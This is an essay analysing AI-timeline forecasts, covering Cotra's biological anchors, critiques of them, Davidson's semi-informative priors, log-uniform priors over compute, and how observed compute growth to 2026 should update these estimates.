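Training might also mix many horizons. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody has measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which increases training compute by five OOMs.

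The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything similar soon. If the genome anchor were right, it would have cost only about $2 million to train a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person, but as of 2020 nobody had done it.

### The adjustment for inefficiency

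At this stage, Cotra applied penalties based partly on Christiano's survey, with one OOM on FLOP/s for the neural network and genome anchors and three OOMs for the lifetime anchor. She later updated against amounts of compute that companies had already used, which raised the lifetime anchor's median by about one more OOM.

The evolution anchor has no adjustment. Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than evolution, for instance with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness, which would be a reason to lower the estimate. But Cotra had also left out some of the computation, and hoped the errors would roughly cancel.

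These adjustments are estimates of the mean offset, m. Cotra called the three OOMs for the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrar[y]", and the others are too. Changing m by one OOM shifts an anchor's whole distribution by one OOM, so these judgments matter about as much as the biological estimates.

### The weights as a mixture prior

The combined distribution is a mixture prior like the earlier one, but with more components. The density at any number of FLOP is

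0.05 × lifetime + 0.20 × short + 0.10 × genome + 0.30 × medium + 0.15 × long + 0.10 × evolution

The remaining 10% of the probability lies above all of them. The medians span 13 OOMs and each component is several OOMs wide, so the mixture spans about 22 OOMs, from the 10^23 FLOP that Cotra ruled out as too little to the upper tail of the evolution anchor.

Cotra worked out several of the weights from the top down. A 90% chance that the evolution anchor or a smaller one would be enough left 10% for "none of these". An 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor or a smaller one left 10% for evolution. Cotra could understand someone using one third instead of 80%, which alone would move the median of the mixture from about 10^35 FLOP to above 10^38.

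If every anchor has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the six-anchor part of the mixture has a mean of 10^34.6 FLOP and a standard deviation of 4.6 OOMs. Most of the variance comes from disagreement between the anchors, whose medians have a weighted standard deviation of 3.5 OOMs. More precise brain measurements would narrow the individual distributions but leave most of this disagreement in place.

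*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion of David Roodman's review of Cotra's work, mentions another way to combine such estimates, the Bayesian rule for two normal distributions that describe the same quantity. The combined mean weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Applied to the six anchors with equal standard deviations of 3 OOMs, this rule gives 10^34.3 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.2 OOMs. The center is almost the same as the mixture's, but the distribution is about a quarter as wide.

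That rule suits six independent measurements of one thing, such as six weighings of a rock. Cotra's anchors are rival accounts of what training requires, so if the long-horizon account is right, the short-horizon one is wrong. Averaging them as if they were measurements would produce a falsely precise estimate despite their disagreement. A mixture avoids this because it keeps each account as a separate possibility.

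### From FLOP to a date

Cotra next estimated when someone could afford each amount of training. Epoch AI lists the main assumptions in its summary of the framework. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

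The result was a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The probability could never exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that nobody would build it this century if the requirement was above the evolution anchor. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the work, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

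### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the method cannot work because a brain and a future AI use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no evidence of how much the other needs. In his view, even a perfect measurement of the brain would not help, because nobody knows what a given amount of computation will achieve, and the first human-level AI might not have a single "number of parameters" or "horizon" of the kind Cotra estimated. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did and, according to *Biological Anchors*, once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

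In the near-match formula, Yudkowsky's position means that s is very large. If s is 8 OOMs and L is 20, even an exact match gives a likelihood ratio of 1.0. The device survey suggests a smaller s of 1.6 OOMs, but that is for energy use, not computation. No one has a set of past cases where we know both a brain's computation and the computation an equally capable machine needs, so past cases can't easily refute Yudkowsky's position, but they don't support it either.

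Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median, thirty years after 2020, matched the writer Charles Platt's joke that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. An analysis with many adjustable inputs can easily end up at a date that already sounded reasonable. This is a fair reason to distrust the inputs, but it isn't evidence for a particular alternative. Moravec's 1988 forecast also relied on a brain estimate, and it now looks better than the view, common then, that human-level AI was too remote to think about.

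### Karnofsky's reply: bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra did this work, conceded much of the criticism. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he considered it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data until AI gradually took over more kinds of work. Computing power was probably not the only obstacle, because developers also have to find ways to let an AI practice the important tasks.

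Karnofsky defended the anchors by arguing that they still limit which dates are reasonable. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animal brains have performed. It would be surprising if nobody had found a way to use all this computation. Karnofsky gave a probability of at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, and considered anything from 25% to 75% defensible for 2060.

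A bound gives a different kind of evidence from a near-match. Suppose someone starts with a log-uniform prior over the 30 OOMs from 10^23 to 10^53 FLOP, then accepts Cotra's 90% chance that the target is at or below 10^41. The probability of each OOM below 10^41 rises from 3.3% to 5%, and the probability of each OOM above it falls to 0.8%. Each OOM below the bound is now six times as probable as each OOM above it. But the bound does not favor 10^28 over 10^40, even though those levels of compute could be reached decades apart at the growth rates people assumed in 2020.

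The evolution anchor is also a rather soft bound. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of it, including several critics' objection that evolution needed an environment as well as brains. Adding a simple simulated environment barely changes the total, but simulating the Earth down to its molecules would raise it to 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt preferred an estimate based on energy, which gives 10^45 if computation is at the physical limit of efficiency, 6 × 10^40 if it is as efficient as a human brain, and 2 × 10^40 if it is as efficient as a human body. These three figures are close to Cotra's, but the molecular one is 19 OOMs above hers. The molecular simulation would surely include a great deal that intelligence doesn't need, though no one knows how much could be left out.

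Yudkowsky also replied more directly that the soft upper bound holds only if the method whose computation is being estimated would work at all. He suspected that scaled-up versions of the language models of the time would stop improving not far above GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That prediction has held up poorly so far. Later models differ from GPT-3 in several ways, but they were clearly developed from it and have kept improving with more computation.

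### Bostock on averaging guesses

In 2026 Bostock, another critic of the forecast, defended Yudkowsky's side by asking when it makes sense to combine rough guesses at all. Bostock's comparison was with a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several guessed numbers to get an unknown one. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the typical error in the product is

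√5 × log10(2) = 0.67 OOMs

This is a factor of about 4.7, which is impressive for an estimate that takes a few minutes. But the estimate depends on all five inputs being roughly right. If one has no connection to the quantity being estimated, the accuracy of the other four does not help.

Bostock accepted that averaging over rival accounts can be sensible, but only if the process that generates them is sound. Bostock took the evolution anchor as a sign that the process behind the anchors was unsound, because nematodes do most of the computation in that anchor, and what individual worms compute seems to have nothing to do with how people became intelligent. Bostock argued that an analyst who kept that anchor may have chosen the others no more carefully.

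Alexander had offered a defense in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and that removing everything except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. The simplified mixture supports this, at least for the median. Giving the full 90% to the medium-horizon anchor moves the median only from 10^35.0 to 10^34.9 FLOP.

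The tails do change, however. The probability that less than 10^30 FLOP is enough, which covers the cases where AI arrives early, falls from 14% to 6%. Cancellation also doesn't answer Bostock, because a guess doesn't become good by sitting between two bad ones. But Bostock's argument has a gap too, because a silly upper estimate is weak evidence about the medium-horizon anchor, which rests on a scaling rule that researchers fitted to real training runs.

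### What happened between 2020 and 2026

By 2026, one part of the forecast could be checked: the growth of effective compute. Effective compute is the computation available multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, here 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's data, John Crox found in 2025 that it had actually grown about 10.7-fold a year. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, coincidentally the same rate Cotra had expected for the total, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

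Cotra expected growth of 0.56 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, but actual growth was 1.03. About three quarters of the 0.47 OOM difference came from algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by only about 30% a year. Much of the rest came from physical computation, partly because developers lengthened their training runs, which Cotra had not included.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress got less time than any other main part of the model. The estimate was based mostly on the sixteen-month halving time for image recognition, which Cotra lengthened, expecting slower progress on a harder and less well-defined task. Keeping the original rate, a 1.7-fold improvement a year, would have removed less than a third of the error in the algorithmic part. Alexander attributes the rest to the image-recognition test being easy, arguing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than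 on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

The largest AI training run in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. A rough date for reaching each anchor comes from dividing the gap between that figure and the anchor by the growth rate.

| Anchor | Distance from 2020 level (OOMs) | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 8.0 | 2034 | 2028 |
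| Genome | 10.5 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15.0 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 18.0 | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates at 3.6-fold growth are earlier than Cotra's because the table leaves out the limits and slowdowns that Cotra assumed. The faster rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by about ten years. To get the same change at the old rate, Cotra would have had to lower the requirement by 5.3 OOMs, more than the gap between the medium-horizon and short-horizon anchors. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, since the short-horizon and evolution dates are 18 years apart at the old rate but less than 10 at the faster one.

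Other people's versions of the model also gave earlier dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Kokotajlo says he replaced the inputs that seemed wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030.

Cotra's own views also changed. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that in 2020 they were close to the model's output, with a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 the median had moved to 2040, and in 2026 Alexander thought it was probably earlier still.

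### Whether the anchors were right

Alexander sees this record as mostly a success for the method. He argues that progress did come from computation, that researchers could measure it in effective FLOP, and that correcting one or two inputs would have produced a very good forecast. He adds that Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than 2050, but that the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not replaced deep learning. The method's successes support the claim that computation sets the pace of AI progress.

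The 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute is not evidence that the brain is a good guide to how much compute human-level AI needs. Growth depended on chip prices, investment and research, so it would have been the same whether the requirement is 10^28 FLOP or 10^41. The likelihood ratio between the anchors from this observation is therefore close to 1. Someone who had picked 10^35 FLOP at random in 2020 and made Cotra's assumptions about growth would have made the same mistake and could now correct it in the same way.

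Alexander also notes that the corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people now expect. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because those expectations partly come from the model itself. Ahuja and Schmidt mention a survey that asked people whose judgment they relied on for AI timelines, and Cotra's report was the second most cited source. The corrected model can be tested only against the actual arrival of human-level AI, not against other forecasts of it.

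In Cotra's report, a horizon is how much experience a model needs for useful feedback in training, which is different from the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. The research organization METR measures task length by how long the tasks would take a person, and in early 2026 AI systems were handling tasks of several hours and approaching a day. Developers had trained these systems largely to predict the next word, a horizon of about a second. Cotra took short horizons seriously partly because skills learned this way might carry over to longer tasks. On that reasoning, success on tasks lasting hours is evidence for the anchor with a horizon of seconds, although Astral Codex Ten treats it as ruling that anchor out.

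Even the arrival of human-level AI would be only weak evidence for the anchors. Suppose it comes in 2030, after ten years of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. Effective compute would then be about 10^33.3 FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's distribution. The density there is 0.078 per OOM in the simplified mixture, compared with 1/22, or 0.045, under a log-uniform prior over the same 22 OOMs. The likelihood ratio in favor of the anchors is therefore 1.7, which would raise a 50% prior to 63%. If human-level AI comes in 2028, the ratio is 1.4.

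## Spreading the prior evenly over orders of magnitude

Yudkowsky denied that the brain's computation is evidence of how much an AI will need. Someone who agrees can still make a forecast by assigning equal probability to each order of magnitude of compute within a range. This is a log-uniform prior, and reference quantities only set the ends of its range.

One argument for spreading the probability over orders of magnitude (OOMs) is that forecasters who start from different quantities will then often agree. In Cotra's formula, for example, training compute grows as the 1.8th power of the model's FLOP/s, so a prior that is flat over the OOMs of one is also flat over the OOMs of the other. A prior that was flat over FLOP/s itself would not be flat over training FLOP, so the answer would depend on which quantity the forecaster started from.

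Suppose the range runs from 10^23 FLOP, roughly the largest training run of 2020, to the evolution anchor at 10^41. That is 18 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so each has a probability of 1/18, or 5.6%, and the first three together have 3/18, or 1/6. This calculation doesn't use the brain's computation. To turn the 1/6 into a date, a forecaster must also predict how fast compute will grow. Three OOMs would have taken 5.4 years at the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, but took 2.9 years at the actual rate.

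Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried a log-uniform prior as one of several ways to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Coefficient Giving's later copy of the report gives a range that starts at 10^21 FLOP, what a brain performs in about two weeks, because developers would probably need to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to debug it. The range ends at 10^41 FLOP. Larger amounts get 20% of the probability, and the 20 orders of magnitude in the range share the other 80% equally, at 4% each.

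By 2020, training runs had ruled out 2.7 of these OOMs, which left 89% of the original probability. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 and that a dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation as in 2020. Together these would take compute 3.3 OOMs past GPT-3, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is then

3.3 × 4%/89% = 15%

A run costing $100 billion would cover 6.3 orders of magnitude and raise the probability to about 28%. Under the cautious assumption, the largest run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-6 Astra already used nearly 10^27 in 2026.

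### Davidson's rule

Most of Davidson's report uses a different kind of prior. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI, and he asks what that person should believe. He treats the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI.

Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to estimate p. If each year is a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was 65/81, which gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, and hardly any ambitious research projects succeed that quickly.

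Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's uniform prior with a more general one, the beta distribution. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and its mean is v/(v + b). The two parameters act like earlier observations, v "virtual successes" and b "virtual failures". The mean is also the probability that the first trial succeeds, f, so 1/f = (v + b)/v.

If p is the chance of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this factor gives another beta distribution, with v unchanged and b + n in place of b. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the new mean:

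v/(v + b + n) = 1/((v + b)/v + n/v) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with f = 1/2 and v = 1. A larger v makes the estimate change less in response to evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a first-trial probability of 1/100 followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success the probability falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110.

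Davidson preferred a v between 0.5 and 1. With v = 1, the chance of no success in n trials is b/(b + n), so success becomes more likely than not after b trials. To choose f, he looked at how long it had taken to develop ambitious technologies, how often inventions had transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians had needed to settle famous conjectures. He considered all of this evidence weak and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as his central value. After 64 failures, the annual probability falls from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years is 4.2%.

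He then tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

| Trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall forecast combined the three definitions and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

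By design, these figures don't account for how capable AI systems are. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. By 2026, AI systems had become much more capable, so the omission probably makes the figures too low.

### What a failure does to the next chance

To compare the two approaches, let one trial be one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. Under the flat prior over 18 OOMs, five failures leave 13 OOMs where the target can be, so the chance of finding it in the next one rises from 1/18 to 1/13. Under Davidson's rule with f = 1/10 and v = 1, the chance falls from 1/10 to 1/(10 + 5), or 1/15.

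This comparison is slightly unfair, because the flat prior makes success certain within 18 OOMs, while Davidson's rule, with these inputs, makes it only two thirds likely. The third column of the table therefore spreads a probability of 2/3 evenly over the 18 OOMs and leaves 1/3 for everything beyond them.

| Failures so far | Flat, certain to succeed within 18 OOMs | Flat, 2/3 within 18 OOMs | Davidson's rule |
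|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/18 | 1/27 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/13 | 1/22 | 1/15 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/17 | 1/20 |
| 15 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/25 |
| 17 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/27 |

With the totals equal, the flat prior gives exactly the same chances as Davidson's rule, but in reverse order. Both start from the same doubt about whether 18 OOMs are enough, but they treat a failure differently. The flat prior is like searching for an object that is equally likely to be in any of 18 boxes. Finding one box empty doesn't change the relative chances of the remaining boxes, so its probability is shared among them in proportion. Davidson's rule is like repeatedly tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Each failed toss is evidence that the coin rarely succeeds, though it doesn't use anything up as opening a box does.

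The search seems the better description if someone has good reason to trust the upper end of the range. Davidson agrees that a log-uniform prior suits people who think AGI is very likely by the time training runs use as much computation as evolution did, and he says his own rule cannot express that belief. His rule better suits someone who suspects the whole project may be much harder than it looks.

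Someone who finds both descriptions plausible can average their forecasts, but the weights have to change as failures come in. Five failures have a probability of 13/18 under the flat prior in the table's second column and 9/14 under Davidson's rule, a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. Equal weights therefore become 53% for the flat prior and 47% for Davidson's rule, and the averaged chance for the next OOM falls only from 7.8% to 7.2%.

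Davidson also considered that AGI might require several separate achievements. The chance of success is then very low at first, because nobody completes all the parts at once, and it rises for some decades before falling. After about 35 years, this version and the simple rule agreed within a factor of 2. But if three independent parts were all known to be missing after 64 years of work, Laplace's 20% for AGI by 2036 would become 0.8% (20% cubed). This result depends heavily on the parts being independent.

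### Would twelve more OOMs be enough?

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) argues for a nearer upper end with a thought experiment. In 2016 a fairy makes all computers a trillion times faster, so projects that would have used 10^23 FLOP can use 10^35. Kokotajlo asks how likely someone would be to build transformative AI by the end of 2020. Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP implies a probability of 50%, and Kokotajlo's answer is 90%.

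He describes five projects that might succeed. Developers could train a game-playing network the size of a brain on the 30,000 games in an online store, or build organizations out of copies of an enormous language model. They could breed intelligent creatures in a simulated world, or let a program invent engineering designs and test them in detailed simulations. In the last project, they would simulate brains whose details are partly guesswork and search for versions that work. Simulating a brain for a year would take about 10^25 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

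In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts the brain project because nobody seemed to have done the same with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A search through 100 generations of 100 worms would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replies that the brain project is the least likely of the five to work, but still gives it a more than 50% chance. He later adds that there is perhaps a 20% chance that larger models will soon stop improving as they had before. The 90% therefore depends on the five projects not all failing for the same reason.

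Even a less confident answer would have changed Cotra's forecast. Raising the total probability below 10^35 from 50% to 80%, without changing the shape of the distribution in that range, multiplies every probability there by 1.6. A date that had a cumulative probability of 30% then has 48%, which moves the median from about 2050 to about 2040.

In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, written with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi found the five projects worrying but objected that nobody would have twelve more orders of magnitude of compute soon. He argued that if the most convincing routes to transformative AI need an unattainable amount of compute, some readers might reasonably expect it later than they did before. He also pointed out that computers' data transfer speed grows much more slowly than their calculation speed.

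Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* that he did not expect twelve more OOMs soon either, and was using them as an upper end. His example is a bridge that might need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. After learning that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, we can be almost certain that the new bridge needs less, and the probability above that figure should be spread over everything below it, including the smallest amounts. With a log-uniform prior, this raises the chance that the bridge needs less than 10^4 tons from 29% to 55%.

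Shimi compared this to learning that a trillion dollars would be enough to make something, which he thought was no reason to believe a million might be enough. Kokotajlo objected to the shape of the resulting distribution. If someone gives 80% to the first twelve OOMs but only 20% to the first six, the seventh to twelfth must hold 60%, or 10% each. The first six then hold only 3.3% each, as do the six after the twelfth if the remaining 20% is spread over them, up to the evolution anchor. Kokotajlo asked why anyone would give the eleventh OOM so much more probability than the thirteenth, given how little people know about AI. Spreading the 80% evenly over the first twelve would put 40% on the first six.

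Another participant in the discussion gives a counterexample in which the probability does not spread evenly. Someone tosses two coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if only the second is heads, and 3 if neither is. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3, but the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50% because it depends only on the first coin, so the lost 25% all goes to a score of 2. Similarly, a forecaster might think that transformative AI within a few OOMs would require a surprising new idea, and that the twelve-OOM projects are no evidence about whether anyone will have one.

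The two positions can be combined in one calculation. Let the compute needed by existing methods be log-uniform over 18 OOMs, and add an independent 20% chance that a new idea makes six OOMs enough. The probability that six are enough is then

1 − 0.8 × 12/18 = 47%

If existing methods certainly need no more than twelve OOMs, it becomes

1 − 0.8 × 6/12 = 60%

Spreading the lost probability evenly over all the remaining possibilities would have given 64%. Kokotajlo is therefore right about the direction of the shift, and the objection changes its size only slightly. The objection makes a large difference only if existing methods could not work with fewer than seven more orders of magnitude (OOMs). In that case, the probability for the first six OOMs stays at 20% whatever anyone learns about twelve OOMs, but that restriction is the kind of claim Kokotajlo wants people to justify.

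His numbers allow a moderate peak. He suggests that someone with 80% at twelve OOMs should have at least 50% at nine and 25% at six. This puts 4.2% on each of the first six OOMs and 10% on each of the last three, so the probability per OOM can more than double across the range. The argument counts against a steep peak but doesn't show that the distribution should be flat.

The disagreement about the first six OOMs is now partly settled, because effective compute, growing at 1.03 OOMs a year, passed six OOMs above its 2020 level during 2026. If that counts as six failures, the person who had put 20% on the first six and 60% on the next six should now give the next six 60/80, or 75%. The person who had put 40% on each should give the next six 40/60, or 67%. The person who was more skeptical about the first six therefore now has the higher forecast for the next six, unless the failures also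 lower the 80% that both had put on all twelve.

### Where the range ends

A log-uniform prior needs an upper end, because probability can't be spread evenly over infinitely many orders of magnitude. The table starts each range at 10^23 FLOP and uses upper ends that people have proposed.

| Upper end (FLOP) | Reason for it | Width (OOMs) | Chance for the next three OOMs | Chance for the next OOM after five failures |
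|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | Kokotajlo's twelve OOMs | 12 | 25% | 1/7 |
| 10^41 | Evolution anchor | 18 | 17% | 1/13 |
| 10^45 | Evolution's energy, used at the physical limit of efficiency | 22 | 14% | 1/17 |
| 10^60 | Simulating the Earth's molecules | 37 | 8% | 1/32 |

The probability of early success varies threefold with the choice of range, and that choice matters more after failures. A forecaster who says that no scale is special but uses evolution's computation as the upper end is still relying on a biological reference, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to the end of a range as much as to its center.

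Keeping some probability beyond the upper end of the range makes the forecast less fragile. If the range covers 18 orders of magnitude and the first 17 have failed, a forecaster who put all the probability inside the range must give success in the last one a 100% chance. If the forecaster had kept 20% for larger amounts, the chance would be only 18%. This seems much more sensible, because 17 failures would be a good reason to doubt the upper end.

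The lower end of a flat prior hardly matters once compute has passed it, because only the remaining range counts. The starting point matters more under Davidson's rule, because the number of failures counted depends on it. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 per year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable. The chance is 8.9% if the count starts in 1956, and 3.3% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

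The starting point can reverse the order of two forecasts. One of Davidson's versions gives AGI a 50% chance by human-lifetime compute, or 10^24 FLOP, and counts failures from 1956. Another gives it a 50% chance only by 10^41 FLOP, but counts failures from 10^21 FLOP. On the cautious spending assumption, the second version gives the higher probability of AGI by 2036, 13% against 8.9%, because it counts fewer than three OOMs of failure, compared with almost 18 in the first.

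### What counts as a trial

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month. These forecasts differ only because of the trial length. Davidson avoids this problem by choosing the first-trial probability to match a chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in 20 years. Shorter trials then get a smaller first-trial probability, and the forecast stays the same.

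That does not settle whether to count trials in years, research or compute. Davidson's central estimate is nearly four times as high when trials are measured in compute rather than calendar years, mainly because compute grows so fast that many trials fit into a few years. The gap could become far larger. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute growth in the first year after AI takes over all AI research at a company. That year would be one trial if each calendar year counts as a trial, but about 1,400 if each 1% increase in effective compute does.

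To move from research to compute, Davidson also had to decide how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of total research. He chose about five, because image-recognition algorithms had improved 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings, while total research roughly doubled. With the cautious spending assumption and his central first-trial probability, this gives a 7% probability by 2036. Using one doubling of compute instead gives 13%, and using ten gives 4.4%. A single measurement on one image-recognition test is weak evidence for choosing between these values.

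A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects the approach altogether, because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials. Davidson's defense is that his rule doesn't need trials. It can be read as a distribution over the total effort required and judged only by whether its shape is reasonable. This answers the commenter, but Davidson admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose that shape over another.

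### Whether having no favored scale is an assumption

Before any failures are observed, both methods treat every order of magnitude of compute alike. The flat prior gives each one the same probability, while Davidson's rule gives each the same unknown chance of success. Davidson justified his rule by assuming that every 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. If every additional FLOP were equally likely to do so, nearly all of the trials so far would have happened in the last few years, and the decades of earlier failure would provide almost no evidence.

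A prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude implies that human-level AI is as likely to need between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP as between 10^24 and 10^25, even though the smaller amount is close to human-lifetime compute. This is a substantive belief, though a reasonable one for someone who cannot say whether the answer is nearer to 10^25 or 10^35. Someone who thinks there is even a modest chance that the brain is a good guide to the compute required should not accept it, and can instead use a mixture prior in which the flat distribution is only one component.

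The prior is flat over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, but it is flat over years only if compute grows by the same number of OOMs each year. If growth slows from one OOM a year to a quarter of an OOM, each year gets a quarter as much probability as before. Someone who has no idea how much compute AGI needs or when it will arrive might want to treat all OOMs alike and all years alike, but no prior can do both when growth is uneven.

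## Passing human-lifetime compute: what the update should be

Under a flat prior, it has no special significance when a training run passes the computation of a human lifetime. It matters to someone who thinks the brain is a good guide, because they had placed some of their probability below that amount. Developers passed it years ago. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. How much less that person should now trust the brain as a guide depends first on where they expected the target to be.

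### From a brain to a training run

Human-lifetime compute, 10^24 FLOP, is Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed multiplied by about 32 years, which Cotra chose as the time an intelligent person needs to grow from infancy to peak productivity. The exact age matters far less than the brain's speed, which is uncertain by about two OOMs in either direction. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes observes that the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults, but using 15 years instead of 32 lowers the total by only 0.3 OOMs.

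Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's Dota program on 200 lifetimes of play, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, these average 2.8 orders of magnitude more experience than a person gets. But these figures measure data, not computation. GPT-3's training used about a third of human-lifetime compute because the model was much smaller than a brain.

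Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution has built in, such as what a face looks like or how edges separate objects, and a model might need extra training to catch up. For these reasons, and because of Christiano's survey (which Byrnes thinks counts inefficiency twice), Cotra set the median at 10^27 FLOP, three OOMs above the reference. The distribution had a standard deviation of about five OOMs and a longer tail on the high side.

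Cotra gave even this version a weight of only 5%, and saw two ways it could be true. The first was that a model much smaller than the brain would be enough, trained with feedback every few seconds. In Cotra's scaling formula, a model with a thousandth of the brain's FLOP/s and feedback every one to ten seconds needs 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly the right amount. But AI architectures would then have to be far more efficient than the brain's. The second was that researchers would train a large model on far less data than the trends implied, but Cotra knew of no likely way to do that within a few years.

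### The chance that the target lies further on

Suppose the largest run so far used c FLOP and nobody has reached the target. If developers would have succeeded with any sufficient amount of compute, the only thing we have learned is that the target is above c. The likelihood ratio is then

P(target > c, if the reference is informative) / P(target > c, if it is not)

Let H1 be a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, centered on 10^27 FLOP, and let H0 be a log-uniform prior from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP. If failure extends to 10^26 FLOP, half a standard deviation below the center of H1, then 69% of H1 and 85% of H0 (17 of its 20 OOMs) lie above that point. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 is therefore 0.69/0.85, or 0.81. For failure up to 10^28 FLOP, it is 0.31/0.75, or 0.41.

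| No success up to (FLOP) | Beyond it under H1 | Beyond it under H0 | Likelihood ratio | A 50% weight on H1 becomes | Chance of success in the next OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 93% | 95% | 0.98 | 50% | 8% |
| 10^26 | 69% | 85% | 0.81 | 45% | 16% |
| 10^28 | 31% | 75% | 0.41 | 29% | 19% |
| 10^30 | 7% | 65% | 0.10 | 9% | 13% |
| 10^32 | 0.6% | 55% | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

Passing human-lifetime compute is almost no evidence against H1, because someone who expected the target at 10^27 never expected much at 10^24. Most of the update comes between 10^26 and 10^30.

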